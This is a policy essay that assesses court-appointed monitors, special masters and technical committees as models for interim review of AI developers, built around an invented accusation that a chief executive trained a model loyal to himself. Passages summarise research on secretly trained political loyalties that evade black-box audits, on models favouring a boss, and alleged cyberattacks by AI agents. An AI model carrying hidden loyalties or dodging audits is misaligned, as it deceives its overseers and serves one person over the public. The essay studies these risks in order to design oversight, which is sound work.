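# Court-appointed monitors, special masters and examiners as models for interim independent review of AI developers

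## How an outside reviewer could check an accusation against a company

Court-appointed monitors, special masters and examiners are independent outsiders who enter an organisation to inspect its records, interview its staff and report to whoever sent them. A compliance monitor checks whether a company complies with a settlement, agreement or court order. A special master does part of a US federal judge's work, and an examiner investigates the debtor in a US bankruptcy case. This section calls all of them "reviewers". Most monitors arrive after the company has admitted wrongdoing or a court has found it. An interim review would come earlier, after someone has accused the company but before any court or agency has reached a conclusion. Interim review is particularly relevant to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because they train and use their strongest models internally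 before anyone outside can see them.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Outsiders often cannot settle an insider's serious accusation because the company denies it and holds the records that would show who is right. An official who hears the accusation can act on it publicly and risk wrecking an innocent company, or wait for proof while any harm continues.

On 22 November 2010, FBI agents searched the offices of Level Global Investors, a hedge fund with roughly $4 billion in assets, for evidence of insider trading. To get the warrant, an agent had sworn that a former analyst, Sam Adondakis, told the firm's founder, David Ganek, where his inside information came from. Adondakis later denied this under oath, according to The Marshall Project's *For Want of a Nail* (2018). Officials tipped off reporters, and the Wall Street Journal soon had photographs of agents carrying boxes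 out of the building. The firm did not survive the public search, closing on 11 February 2011. Prosecutors never charged Ganek or the firm, according to Institutional Investor's *Level Global Founder David Ganek Loses Fight Against the Feds*.

Even so, Level Global was not clearly innocent. Adondakis admitted to his own insider trading. When Ganek sued, a federal appeals court held in 2017 that the other allegations in the warrant application would have justified the search even without the disputed statement. The officials may well have had good reason to look at the firm's records, but it was the publicity that drove investors away. Ganek has said the firm could have survived if prosecutors had made clear that he was not their target. He has an interest in saying so, but the speed of the collapse fits his account.

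The same thing happened on a far larger scale to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Prosecutors indicted it for obstruction of justice over shredded documents from its client Enron, and its other clients left. Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that the firm had shrunk from 28,000 US employees to a skeleton staff by the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its conviction in 2005. The ruling came too late to revive the firm, and it didn't declare the firm innocent, because the Court's objection was to the trial judge's instructions to the jury.

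The standard example of the opposite failure is Bernard Madoff, who ran a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, received six substantive complaints about him between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008, according to its inspector general's Senate testimony (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One complainant wrote repeatedly, and the 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009) concluded that proper follow-up at any point from 1992 could have exposed the fraud well before he confessed.

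The SEC ran two investigations and three examinations, but its staff never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In 1992 they sought Depository Trust Company records, which would have shown whether any trading had happened, but got them from Madoff instead of from the company. In a later examination they drafted a letter asking the securities dealers' association for trading data, then didn't send it because the data would take too long to read. In another, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for clearing his trades replied that his account had no activity for the period, and nobody followed up. The SEC had the accusation and the power to inspect, but it sent relatively inexperienced staff who relied on Madoff for the evidence.

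A reviewer at an AI developer could find this harder to avoid than the SEC did, because share trades leave records with outside institutions, whereas a company's internal use of its own model may leave records only in its own systems. California may have run into this problem with OpenAI. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that the state sued in November 2026 over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. These allegations are made "on information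 and belief" and are not findings. If they are accurate, even an official with subpoena power can end up seeing mostly what the company chooses to hand over.

### The engineer's accusation

An invented case puts these difficulties together. An engineer at an AI developer goes to a state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, and makes two allegations about the company's chief executive:

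- The chief executive has used an unreleased model for private political ends, outside the normal logging that records who asks the model for what.
- The chief executive has had a version of the model trained to favour the chief executive's own interests.

The company denies both. Nobody outside it has confirmed either.

Someone with an accusation against a company could plausibly take it to a state attorney general. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, June 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection.

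The engineer may be right, lying out of some grievance, or honestly mistaken. An honest mistake is a real possibility on the second allegation, because some models tend to side with a boss without being trained to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on how much of a planned investment to cut. Each model saw a document showing that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Some models were told that they reported to the chief executive, others that they reported to the board or to an outside auditor, and all were told to be objective.

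So and Imas then compared forecasts that just missed the bonus target with forecasts that just cleared it. When the forecast fell short, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percentage points of the budget, while models reporting to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3. The 3.8-point difference is modest and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065), though the difference is significant when the board and auditor groups are combined. Three of the eight models showed no significant lean, and most of the eight were older or smaller models. Still, an engineer who noticed a lean like this in the company's own model could sincerely take it for deliberate training.

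Deliberate training is also possible, and hard to detect from outside. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations that met this condition, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not. Five standard techniques for detecting the loyalty by prompting the models and reading their replies found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, the best result was detection in 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. A second AI model read samples of the data and picked out planted examples, though less precisely as they became rarer.

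The engineer named the person whom the model supposedly favours, so a reviewer would start with the most useful clue, but only the company has the training data.

### Findings, injunctions, settlements and privilege

A finding is a formal conclusion by a court or agency about whether a company did what it is accused of. Neither the engineer's statement nor an attorney general's decision to sue is a finding. Each official step has a threshold, which is the strength of evidence or other condition it requires. In an ordinary US civil case, the threshold for a finding against a company is that the claim is more likely true than not.

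An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge could, for example, order the developer to preserve its usage logs. Lehman and Phelps note in *Consent Decree* that a court may hold a party in contempt for disobeying and impose other penalties. Judges usually grant a lasting injunction at the end of a case, but they can grant a temporary one earlier to keep things as they are while the case continues.

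A settlement is an agreement that ends a dispute without a full trial, often without any admission of fault. A consent decree is a settlement made into a court order, so the court keeps authority over the case and can enforce the terms. Decrees covering US police departments are the familiar example. City of Minneapolis' *Consent decree explained* describes the usual sequence, in which the Justice Department finds evidence of a pattern of unlawful policing and then negotiates a decree with the city. The decree often names an independent monitor, who becomes involved only after these steps and whose team reports to the court and the community.

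Legal privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The underlying facts remain open to investigators, so emailing a developer's usage logs to its lawyers would not make the logs privileged. A memo in which the lawyers assessed those logs normally would be privileged, and a company that shows it to an outsider risks losing that protection. Even an honest company therefore has a reason to withhold such documents from a reviewer.

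### Five questions that tell reviewers apart

*What Does it Mean to be a Monitor?*, by the US law professor Root, separates four kinds of monitor: those who check compliance with a court's orders, those who check compliance with a settlement, those who look for the causes of misconduct and recommend reforms, and those whom an organisation hires on its own initiative to win back public trust. Root's earlier *Modern-Day Monitorships* (2016) argues that these purposes need different structures and that universal rules for monitors may be misguided. The same caution applies to using any of the four kinds as a model for reviewing AI developers.

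A court, an agency, a prosecutor or the company itself may appoint the reviewer. Whoever appoints the reviewer can usually remove them too, and in the engineer's case, letting the company appoint the reviewer could mean letting the accused do so. The outside specialists who already work inside OpenAI and Anthropic are there with those companies' consent.

According to Root, organisations get monitors once someone has found misconduct. The law firm Orrick objected that this leaves out "proactive" monitors, which *What Does it Mean to Be a Monitor?* (2017) describes as starting work as a precaution, without any legal action or settlement. Writing later as Veronica Root Martinez, Root stated the condition more loosely. *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (Root Martinez, 2026) describes monitorships as extraordinary interventions for when trust in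 a firm's internal governance has broken down. Because trust can break down well before anyone has proved misconduct, this condition could let a reviewer start earlier.

Reviewers' powers vary. Some reviewers may check only a fixed list of terms, while others may investigate any problem they find. At an AI developer, the reviewer's powers would have to cover technical material as well as documents and interviews. A reviewer who could only question the model would be in the same position as the outside auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, and would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty.

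Companies commonly pay for their own compliance monitors. This spares the public the expense, but it also gives the monitor a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

A court-ordered monitor reports to the judge, while a monitor whom an organisation hires to restore its reputation reports to the public. Root points out that court involvement brings norms of public disclosure, which may deter companies from agreeing to a monitor. In the engineer's case, the chief executive could suppress a report that went only to the company. A public report could harm the developer as the search harmed Level Global, even if the accusation turned out to be false.

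### The argument for interim review

Interim review would let the attorney general send in a trusted technical reviewer confidentially and decide what to do after the review, instead of going public or waiting for proof. The argument that this could work has five premises.

1. A court or agency may order a confidential inspection on weaker evidence than it would need for a public finding. The reasoning is that a mistaken inspection does a company much less damage than a mistaken finding.
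2. A technical reviewer with access could tell a true accusation from a false one. In the engineer's case that means establishing whether the chief executive used the model outside the logs, and whether someone trained a version to favour the chief executive or the model merely leans that way.
3. The inspection can stay confidential without anyone burying its result. Clients, investors and the press would not hear of an unproven accusation, yet a confirmed one would reach somebody with the power to act.
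4. The reviewer can be independent and competent. Few people understand the systems of a leading AI developer, and many of those who do have worked for one or hope to.
5. Someone has the authority to appoint a reviewer. Otherwise the inspection depends on the consent of a company whose chief executive is the person under suspicion.

The argument needs all five, and some of them depend on each other. An inspection does the company little harm only while it stays secret, so a leak would undercut the case for ordering one on weak evidence. Similarly, an inspection can tell true accusations from false ones only if the reviewer is competent. A reviewer who looks in the wrong place and reports that all is well could leave the attorney general worse off than having no reviewer, because the next engineer to come forward would be accusing a company that had already passed an inspection.

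## Compliance monitors under deferred prosecution agreements

Compliance monitors are probably the best known of the reviewers who enter US companies, and many arrive under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). In a DPA, prosecutors file criminal charges against a company but put off the trial, and they later drop the charges if the company meets the agreement's terms, which can include hiring and paying a monitor. Prosecutors also use monitors in non-prosecution agreements, where they file no charges, and in plea agreements, where the company pleads guilty and is convicted.

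### From charge to dismissal

The DPA between Raytheon, a US defence contractor, and the Department of Justice (2024) shows the usual sequence. In October 2024 prosecutors filed two conspiracy charges with a federal court in New York, one over bribes to win defence contracts from the Qatari government and the other over Raytheon's failure to disclose those bribes to the State Department.

Raytheon then accepted a written account of the scheme as true and agreed that prosecutors could use it as evidence if the case went to trial. A company that breaks such an agreement therefore faces trial having already conceded most of the case against it.

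Raytheon also agreed to pay a penalty of $252.3 million and to forfeit $36.7 million in proceeds. The penalty reflected a 20% discount for cooperation and improvements to its compliance programme, although prosecutors recorded that Raytheon had at first withheld material information and given them misleading presentations.

The agreement runs for three years from the filing of the charges or the hiring of the monitor, whichever comes later. Prosecutors can extend it by up to a year, or end it early if circumstances change so much that the company no longer needs a monitor.

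Prosecutors insisted on a monitor because some of Raytheon's new compliance measures were unfinished or untested. The company's history probably counted against it too. In 2013 it had settled a civil case about arms exports and agreed to hire an independent compliance officer to oversee the settlement, and it took part in the bribery scheme during the same period. This suggests that an outsider assigned to check one area of a company's conduct can miss violations in another.

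If Raytheon complies, prosecutors must ask the court to dismiss the charges permanently within six months of the agreement's end. If prosecutors believe the company has breached the terms, they must notify it in writing and give it 30 days to explain. After that, prosecutors alone decide whether there was a breach and whether to prosecute. The agreement doesn't protect any individual from prosecution.

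### The monitor's work

The company starts the selection by nominating candidates. Raytheon, for example, had to nominate three and rank them. Each candidate had to certify that they had not worked for the company in the previous two years and had no other ties to it. Raytheon also promised not to employ the monitor for three years afterwards. Prosecutors could choose any of the three or ask for more names.

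The Justice Department's Criminal Division now selects monitors through a procedure that its head at the time set out in May 2025 (Galeotti, 2025, *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*). The company nominates three to five candidates, and prosecutors interview each one. A standing committee that includes an ethics official then votes on the prosecutors' choice, the head of the division reviews it, and the Deputy Attorney General's office must approve it.

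Once hired, the monitor writes a work plan. Raytheon and the prosecutors can comment on it, and the prosecutors settle any dispute. The monitor then reads policies and records, watches procedures at a sample of sites, interviews directors, employees and business partners, and tests the compliance programme. The monitor concentrates on the riskiest areas, is not expected to examine the whole business, and may rely on the company's own audits if they seem good enough. Raytheon must provide the documents, facilities and staff that the monitor reasonably requests within its remit. If Raytheon withholds something as legally privileged and the two sides can't agree, prosecutors decide whether to press for it.

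| Step | Latest date under the Raytheon agreement |
|---|---|
| Raytheon nominates candidates | 20 business days after signing |
| Prosecutors choose the monitor | 60 days after signing (a target) |
| Monitor submits the first work plan | 60 days after hiring |
| First review begins | 120 days after hiring |
| Monitor delivers the first report | 150 days after the first review begins |
| Second review begins | 180 days after the first report |
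| Monitor delivers the second report | 120 days after the second review begins |
| Third review begins | 150 days after the second report |
| Monitor delivers the third report | 120 days after the third review begins |

Each report goes to the board and the prosecutors at the same time, and normally stays unpublished. Raytheon must adopt the monitor's recommendations or propose an alternative that serves the same purpose. If Raytheon and the monitor still disagree, prosecutors take the dispute into account when they judge whether the company has complied. After the third review, the monitor certifies whether the compliance programme is reasonably designed and carried out to prevent and detect violations. If the programme doesn't meet that standard, prosecutors can extend the agreement or declare a breach.

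A monitor who comes across new wrongdoing should by default tell the company's general counsel, its chief compliance officer or the board's audit committee. The monitor should lean towards going straight to prosecutors, without telling the company, if the suspected wrongdoing involves senior management, obstruction of justice or a serious risk of harm.

### A contract, with little role for a judge

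People use "monitor" for reviewers with quite different legal standing. A monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement gets its powers from a contract between the company and prosecutors, and no judge appoints it. Monitors under consent decrees and injunctions work under a court order, so the parties need a judge to end the oversight. A federal judge ended oversight of the Oakland police in September 2026, after 23 years, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The Teamsters union and the Trump administration also needed a judge to approve their deal to ease decades of federal oversight, according to Law360's *Teamsters Set To Shed Federal Monitors After Judge's OK*.

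*Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) allows for criminal cases in which the Justice Department only recommends a candidate and the court or its probation office selects the monitor.

A DPA goes before a court only because the Speedy Trial Act gives federal prosecutors 70 days to bring a charged defendant to trial, so the two sides must ask a judge to pause that deadline while the agreement runs. Judge Richard Leon refused to do so for Fokker Services, a Dutch company. According to Midpage's *United States v. Fokker Services*, the company had reported its own possible violations of US sanctions and export controls, and had negotiated an 18-month DPA with $21 million in fines and no independent monitor. Leon thought this far too lenient and wanted a bigger fine, a longer term and "a monitor trusted by the Court", as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Clifford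 Chance Partner Edward O’Callaghan on the Fokker Services Deferred Prosecution* quotes him.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, overruled him in April 2016. In *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.*, Judge Srinivasan (2016) wrote for the court that the Constitution leaves charging decisions, including decisions to drop charges, mainly to the executive branch, and that judges generally can't second-guess them. Crowell & Moring's *Courts Can Bark But Can't Bite* (2016) explains that the ruling left the trial judge to check that the agreement lets the company demonstrate that it is obeying the law, and that the parties aren't using it to evade the trial deadline.

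The ruling binds only the federal trial court in Washington, but its reasoning would apply to any DPA. A judge can't block an agreement because she thinks the company needs a monitor. She would probably also have little say if prosecutors chose a weak monitor or dismissed a good one early.

### Justice Department policy from 2008 to 2026

The Justice Department wrote its first general rules for these monitors after a dispute over one monitor's fees. John Ashcroft, a former US Attorney General, stood to receive between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months as a company's monitor, according to *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). The acting Deputy Attorney General responded in March 2008 with nine principles (Morford, *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*,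 2008).

Morford wanted to stop officials from handing this lucrative work to friends. A committee had to consider the candidates, so that no US Attorney or division head could choose or veto a monitor alone, and the company had to promise not to employ the monitor for at least a year after the job ended. He also limited the job to reducing the risk that the misconduct will recur, writing that the "monitor's mandate is not to investigate historical misconduct." A monitor may need to understand past misconduct, but only to judge whether the company's reforms are working. He added that technical or scientific experts might suit some assignments better than lawyers, so the policy would at least allow an AI specialist to serve.

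Prosecutors' enthusiasm for monitors has varied since then. Their use in foreign bribery cases had been declining until Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco issued more favourable guidance in October 2021, according to Winston & Strawn's *The Revival of Corporate Monitorships in Global FCPA Resolutions* (2022). Galeotti's memorandum of 12 May 2025 pushed the other way. It replaced the Criminal Division's memoranda of 2009, 2018 and 2023 while keeping Morford's principles, and it requires prosecutors to consider four factors before they impose a monitor:

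1. The risk that the company will again commit crimes that significantly affect US interests, such as sanctions evasion, health care fraud or helping drug cartels.
2. Whether another government body, such as the company's main regulator, can supervise it well enough without a monitor. A record of crimes committed under that regulator's supervision counts in favour of a monitor.
3. How well the compliance programme works when the parties settle, including any change of leadership since the misconduct.
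4. Whether the company has tested its controls and can keep testing and updating them by itself.

Galeotti also tightened control over spending. Every agreement with a monitor must cap the monitor's hourly rates, and the monitor must submit a full budget with the first work plan. Before each phase, the monitor must send an updated estimate to the company and the Criminal Division, and can't begin until the division approves it. Total costs must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime and to the company's profits, size and risks. The company, the monitor and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against what Galeotti calls "monitor overreach".

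These limits address a valid complaint about cost, but they also give prosecutors and the company more chances to narrow an inspection already under way. A monitor who finds something unexpected and wants more time must first persuade the Criminal Division that the extra work is necessary under the agreement.

The Criminal Division did not impose a monitor in any corporate criminal settlement in 2025, according to the *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that represents companies in these negotiations. Mondaq's *Building Trust From Day One* counts one new monitorship that year, probably that of the shipbuilder Austal USA. The Department of Justice's *Monitorships* (2025) lists Austal's monitors under 2025, but they came from a settlement made under President Biden.

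Prosecutors alleged that Boeing had breached a 2021 DPA, which had no monitor, but in 2025 they agreed to withdraw the charge and signed a non-prosecution agreement requiring an "independent compliance consultant". Gibson Dunn's comparison with recent monitorships shows that this role is much weaker. Boeing selects the consultant, subject to the department's approval, and helps write the work plan. It can also reject any recommendation if it gives a reason.

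In March 2026 the department extended a single corporate enforcement policy to all its criminal work except antitrust, as Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports. The policy rules out monitors for most "near miss" companies, which cooperate fully and fix the problem but don't qualify to escape prosecution altogether. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, unless the circumstances are especially bad, such a company gets a non-prosecution agreement of under three years and a penalty 50 to 75% lower.

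Prosecutors still use DPAs. In July 2026 they signed a three-year agreement with an agricultural supply company over bribes to Mexican officials, with a penalty of almost $9.8 million (A&O Shearman's *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026)).

### Monitorships that ended early

The policy change also affected existing monitors. In early 2025 officials asked monitors to stop work and answer questions about their efforts and budgets, then met separately with companies and monitors to hear whether the oversight should continue (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*). A source told Reuters that companies had been pressing the department to remove their monitors (Prentice, *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say*).

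The US Justice Department ended the monitorships of the commodities trader Glencore on 19 March 2025 and of NatWest Markets, part of a British bank, on 4 September. It had also ended Austal USA's by mid-September, according to PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement*. NatWest and Austal agreed to report more to the department themselves instead. Gibson Dunn also lists four companies whose whole agreements ended early: ABB, Honeywell, Stericycle and Albemarle. In 2026 the department was still reviewing existing agreements for early termination, according to Jones, Samie and Slaughter of the law firm Robins Kaplan.

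In September 2025, less than two years after a $4.3 billion settlement over weak controls on illicit money, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was in talks to have a monitor removed. That monitor seems to have stayed into 2026. After press reports that more than $1 billion had flowed through Binance to Iran-backed groups, Casten and Meeks, in *Casten Meeks Letter on Binance and Iran Terrorist Financing Reports*, asked the Justice Department, the Treasury and the two monitors they had imposed for updates. Blumenthal (2026), in *Letter from Sen Blumenthal to Acting AG Todd Blanche*, raised similar concerns in April 2026. The press reports are allegations, and the monitors may have known about the transactions and told the government. The monitors' reports are confidential, so members of Congress had to write letters to try to find out.

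### Glencore from plea to release

Glencore's monitorship is the best documented of those that ended early. It came from plea agreements, which left the company with a criminal conviction that a DPA would have avoided, but prosecutors could still end the monitorship.

In May 2022 Glencore International pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the US law against foreign bribery. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Month in a Minute* (2025), it admitted paying more than $100 million through intermediaries to officials in at least eight countries between 2007 and 2018. A related company, Glencore Ltd., pleaded guilty the same day. The two companies agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle foreign bribery and market manipulation charges, and each accepted a monitor for three years.

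The Justice Department's list dates both appointments to 2022, but the monitorships ended 15 months early, so the three-year terms must have started around June 2023, about a year after the guilty pleas. CryptoSlate's *Binance approaches deal with DOJ to drop outside monitor* puts Glencore's monitoring costs at $142 million over 2023 and 2024, based on the company's annual reports. That is about $71 million a year for two monitors, well above the rate that caused the outcry over Ashcroft, before adjusting for inflation.

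Prosecutors ended Glencore Ltd.'s monitorship with a two-sentence notice to the federal court in Connecticut. In the Department of Justice's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025), they wrote that they had "assessed the facts and circumstances" and were using their "sole discretion" under the plea agreement. Glencore consented, they wrote, although they didn't need its consent. Reuters reported that a judge had granted the department's request for an early end, but the Connecticut notice announced the decision without making a request. Glencore said it was pleased that the government had recognised its efforts. The notice contained nothing about the monitor's findings or whether the compliance programme worked.

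According to Willkie's *Ericsson states it will continue cooperating with DOJ and SEC* (2024), the telecoms company Ericsson signed a DPA in December 2019, and its monitorship began about six months later, in June 2020, and lasted until June 2024.

### The engineer's accusation under a DPA

An attorney general would struggle to use this model to check the engineer's accusation, because a DPA begins with a criminal charge and facts that the company admits. Here the company denies everything, and it isn't clear that either allegation describes a crime. An innocent developer might agree to an inspection to clear its name, but it wouldn't confess to a crime to get one. DPA monitors arrive only after the company has conceded the facts, so they don't support the premise that an inspection can rest on weaker evidence than a finding.

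The company must also be willing to sign. A board can authorise an agreement, as the board of Raytheon's parent company did, so a board that was independent enough could accept a monitor over the chief executive's objections. A chief executive who controlled the board could block the agreement. Even a willing company would nominate the candidates for monitor.

Even if the developer did sign, the monitor would focus on the developer's current controls, not on the past conduct that the engineer alleges. Raytheon's monitor was supposed to learn about the bribery from documents that the company provided, as far as possible, and not to conduct a separate inquiry into it. A monitor could truthfully certify that the developer now logs every use of its models and restricts who can start a training run, without ever learning whether the chief executive had got around those controls the year before.

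The timetable is also too slow for an urgent accusation. Raytheon's schedule allowed 60 days to choose the monitor, 120 to begin the review and 150 to finish it, so the first report could arrive 330 days after signing. By then the developer might have replaced the model in question several times.

The rule about senior management would still be worth copying. In an ordinary internal investigation, the engineer's allegations could go to people who report to the chief executive. Under a clause like the one in Raytheon's agreement, a reviewer would have good grounds to take evidence against the chief executive directly to the authorities, and the company would already have promised not to retaliate.

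## Special masters, court experts and technical committees

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors approve the monitor and the judge has very little say, but in civil cases US federal judges can appoint outsiders themselves. A special master takes over part of the judge's work, and a court-appointed expert gives evidence. In antitrust cases against Microsoft and Google, judges also set up technical committees, small groups of specialists who can read the company's source code and question its engineers. These committees are the closest precedent for a technical inspection of an AI developer.

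### Special masters under Rule 53

Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a judge can appoint a master to do. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the master may only:

- perform duties that the parties have consented to;
- hold trial proceedings and make or recommend findings of fact on issues that no jury will decide, if "some exceptional condition" justifies this or the case needs an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages;
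- deal with matters before or after trial that the district's available judges can't handle effectively and in time.

A master handling pretrial matters can start work before either side has proved its claims. Judges often use such masters to settle disputes over which documents a company must hand over. Rule 53 therefore looks promising for interim review, though a master can only assist a judge in a case that someone has already brought.

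The judge must notify the parties and hear them before appointing a master, and any party can suggest candidates. The master must disclose any tie to the parties, their lawyers or the court that would disqualify a judge. The appointing order must define the master's duties, including any duty to investigate or enforce, and state when the master may talk privately with the judge or with one side. It must also specify what records the master must keep and file, the deadlines and standards for reviewing the master's work, and how the judge will set the master's pay. In the engineer's case, the order could give a master investigative duties and allow private conversations with the judge.

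Unless the appointing order restricts them, masters can regulate the proceedings and take appropriate steps to do their job fairly and efficiently. A master who holds an evidentiary hearing can compel testimony and documents as the judge could. If a party withholds evidence, the master can impose most of the usual penalties, but can only recommend that the judge hold the party in contempt.

The parties normally pay the master. The judge divides the bill according to the size of the dispute, what each party can afford, and how much each party is responsible for a master being needed. The judge can revise the split after deciding the case, so a company found not liable might get its share back.

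A master's factual findings are usually only proposals. The parties generally have 21 days to object, and the judge must then decide the disputed facts afresh ("de novo"), without deferring to the master. The parties can agree, with the judge's approval, to a more deferential review or, in some cases, to treat the master's findings as final. The judge always decides disputed legal conclusions afresh.

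### Court-appointed experts under Rule 706

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert witness who belongs to neither side. The judge can ask the parties for nominations or choose someone else, as long as the expert agrees to serve. The expert must tell the parties about any findings, and either side can question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert to testify and cross-examine them. In most civil cases, the judge decides how the parties split the cost.

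A master can run proceedings and issue orders, whereas an expert appointed under Rule 706 advises and testifies. The appointment alone doesn't entitle the expert to enter a company's offices or search its systems. The expert must also share any findings with the company, so the rule would be a poor fit for a review that had to stay hidden from its chief executive.

Still, a court expert can be very useful once the relevant material is available. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a software copyright case, a programmer had brought Computer Associates' code to his new employer, Altai, and used it for about 30% of one of Altai's programs. Altai then had other programmers rewrite the program. With both companies' consent, the trial judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to help him compare the code. The judge held Altai liable for the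 first version but not for the rewritten one. Altai accepted the ruling on the first version, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling on the rewritten one in 1992.

Without a neutral expert, a judge may have to settle a technical dispute between a company's engineers and a government that has too few of its own. In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton. Kshirsagar argued that Google persuaded a court that separating its systems was "next to impossible" because enforcers had not gathered the engineering talent to contest the claim. This is one lawyer's view, but a state attorney general suing an AI developer could easily end up in the same position.

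### What judges can't hand over

The Supreme Court set a strict limit on trial masters in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957). Judge Walter La Buy had sent two antitrust suits to a master for trial because they were complicated, the trials would be long and his calendar was full. The Court held by five votes to four that none of these was an exceptional condition that justified the referral, which it called "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". It saw complexity as a reason to have an experienced judge hear the case rather than a temporary substitute. The Court would have let a master calculate each plaintiff's damages, but only after the judge had ruled on liability.

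The D.C. Circuit applied this limit in a technology case in 1998. Microsoft had settled an antitrust dispute through a consent decree, and in October 1997 the Justice Department accused it of breaching the decree by requiring computer manufacturers to take its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson temporarily ordered Microsoft to stop. He also appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who specialised in the internet, to take evidence and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law by the end of May 1998.

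Microsoft objected to the appointment and accused Lessig of bias. The D.C. Circuit suspended his work in February 1998 and ended it in June, in *United States v. Microsoft*. The court reasoned that the job was too broad. Without Microsoft's consent, Jackson had asked Lessig to work out what the decree meant and whether Microsoft had broken it, which was the whole dispute, rather than to carry out a defined technical task or check that Microsoft was obeying an order.

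These two decisions predate a 2003 revision of Rule 53 that expressly allowed masters for work before and after trial, so a judge today has more freedom to use them than Jackson had. But the rule still requires an exceptional condition to appoint a master for the trial itself. In the engineer's case, it would be safer for a judge to ask a master to establish whether anyone used the model outside the logs than whether the company had broken the law.

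*Trump v. United States* (2022) is a harder example, because the judge appointed the master before prosecutors had charged anyone. In August 2022 the FBI searched Donald Trump's Florida home under a warrant and took about 13,000 documents, some marked classified. Trump, who was under investigation, asked a federal court for a special master. Judge Aileen Cannon appointed Raymond Dearie, a senior judge from New York, to pick out personal and potentially privileged papers. She also barred investigators from using the seized material in their criminal investigation during the review.

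The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed Judge Cannon on 1 December 2022 and ordered her to dismiss the case. Federal judges can intervene in a criminal investigation before charges only in exceptional circumstances, and the most important test is whether the government has shown callous disregard for the person's constitutional rights. Cannon herself had found no compelling evidence that it had. The appeals court therefore held that she had no power to hear the case, regardless of whether a special master would have been useful.

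The ruling doesn't forbid appointing a master before charges are filed. In April 2018, about four months before prosecutors charged Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen, Judge Kimba Wood appointed Barbara Jones, a retired judge, to screen material the FBI had seized from him. Prosecutors had dropped their opposition to a master before the appointment. Jones and Dearie both sorted documents the government already held, and neither had to find out whether an accusation was true.

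The engineer's case also differs in that Trump wanted a master to restrain an investigation, whereas an attorney general would want one to assist it. The Eleventh Circuit's objection would not apply to an attorney general who sued under a valid statute, but the attorney general would still need a case before the court. Rule 53 governs how judges use a master in a case they can already hear, and it doesn't give them power over a company that nobody has sued.

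### The Microsoft technical committee

Microsoft's technical committee came out of an antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in May 1998. In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but threw out an order to split up the company. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and nine of the states, and a court made the settlement a final judgment in November 2002.

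The judgment created a committee of three software experts. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose one, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which had grown to about 40 people by 2006. The committee had offices near Microsoft, read source code under a confidentiality agreement, interviewed employees, tested software before release and investigated complaints.

*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the Microsoft committee's experience for guidance on the Google case. It attributes the committee's success largely to deep access to Microsoft's staff, code and products, and also credits the committee with turning the judgment's broad wording into measurable tests of compliance. The contributors are researchers, lawyers and industry staff, and some have an interest in strict oversight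 of Google, including one from DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine.

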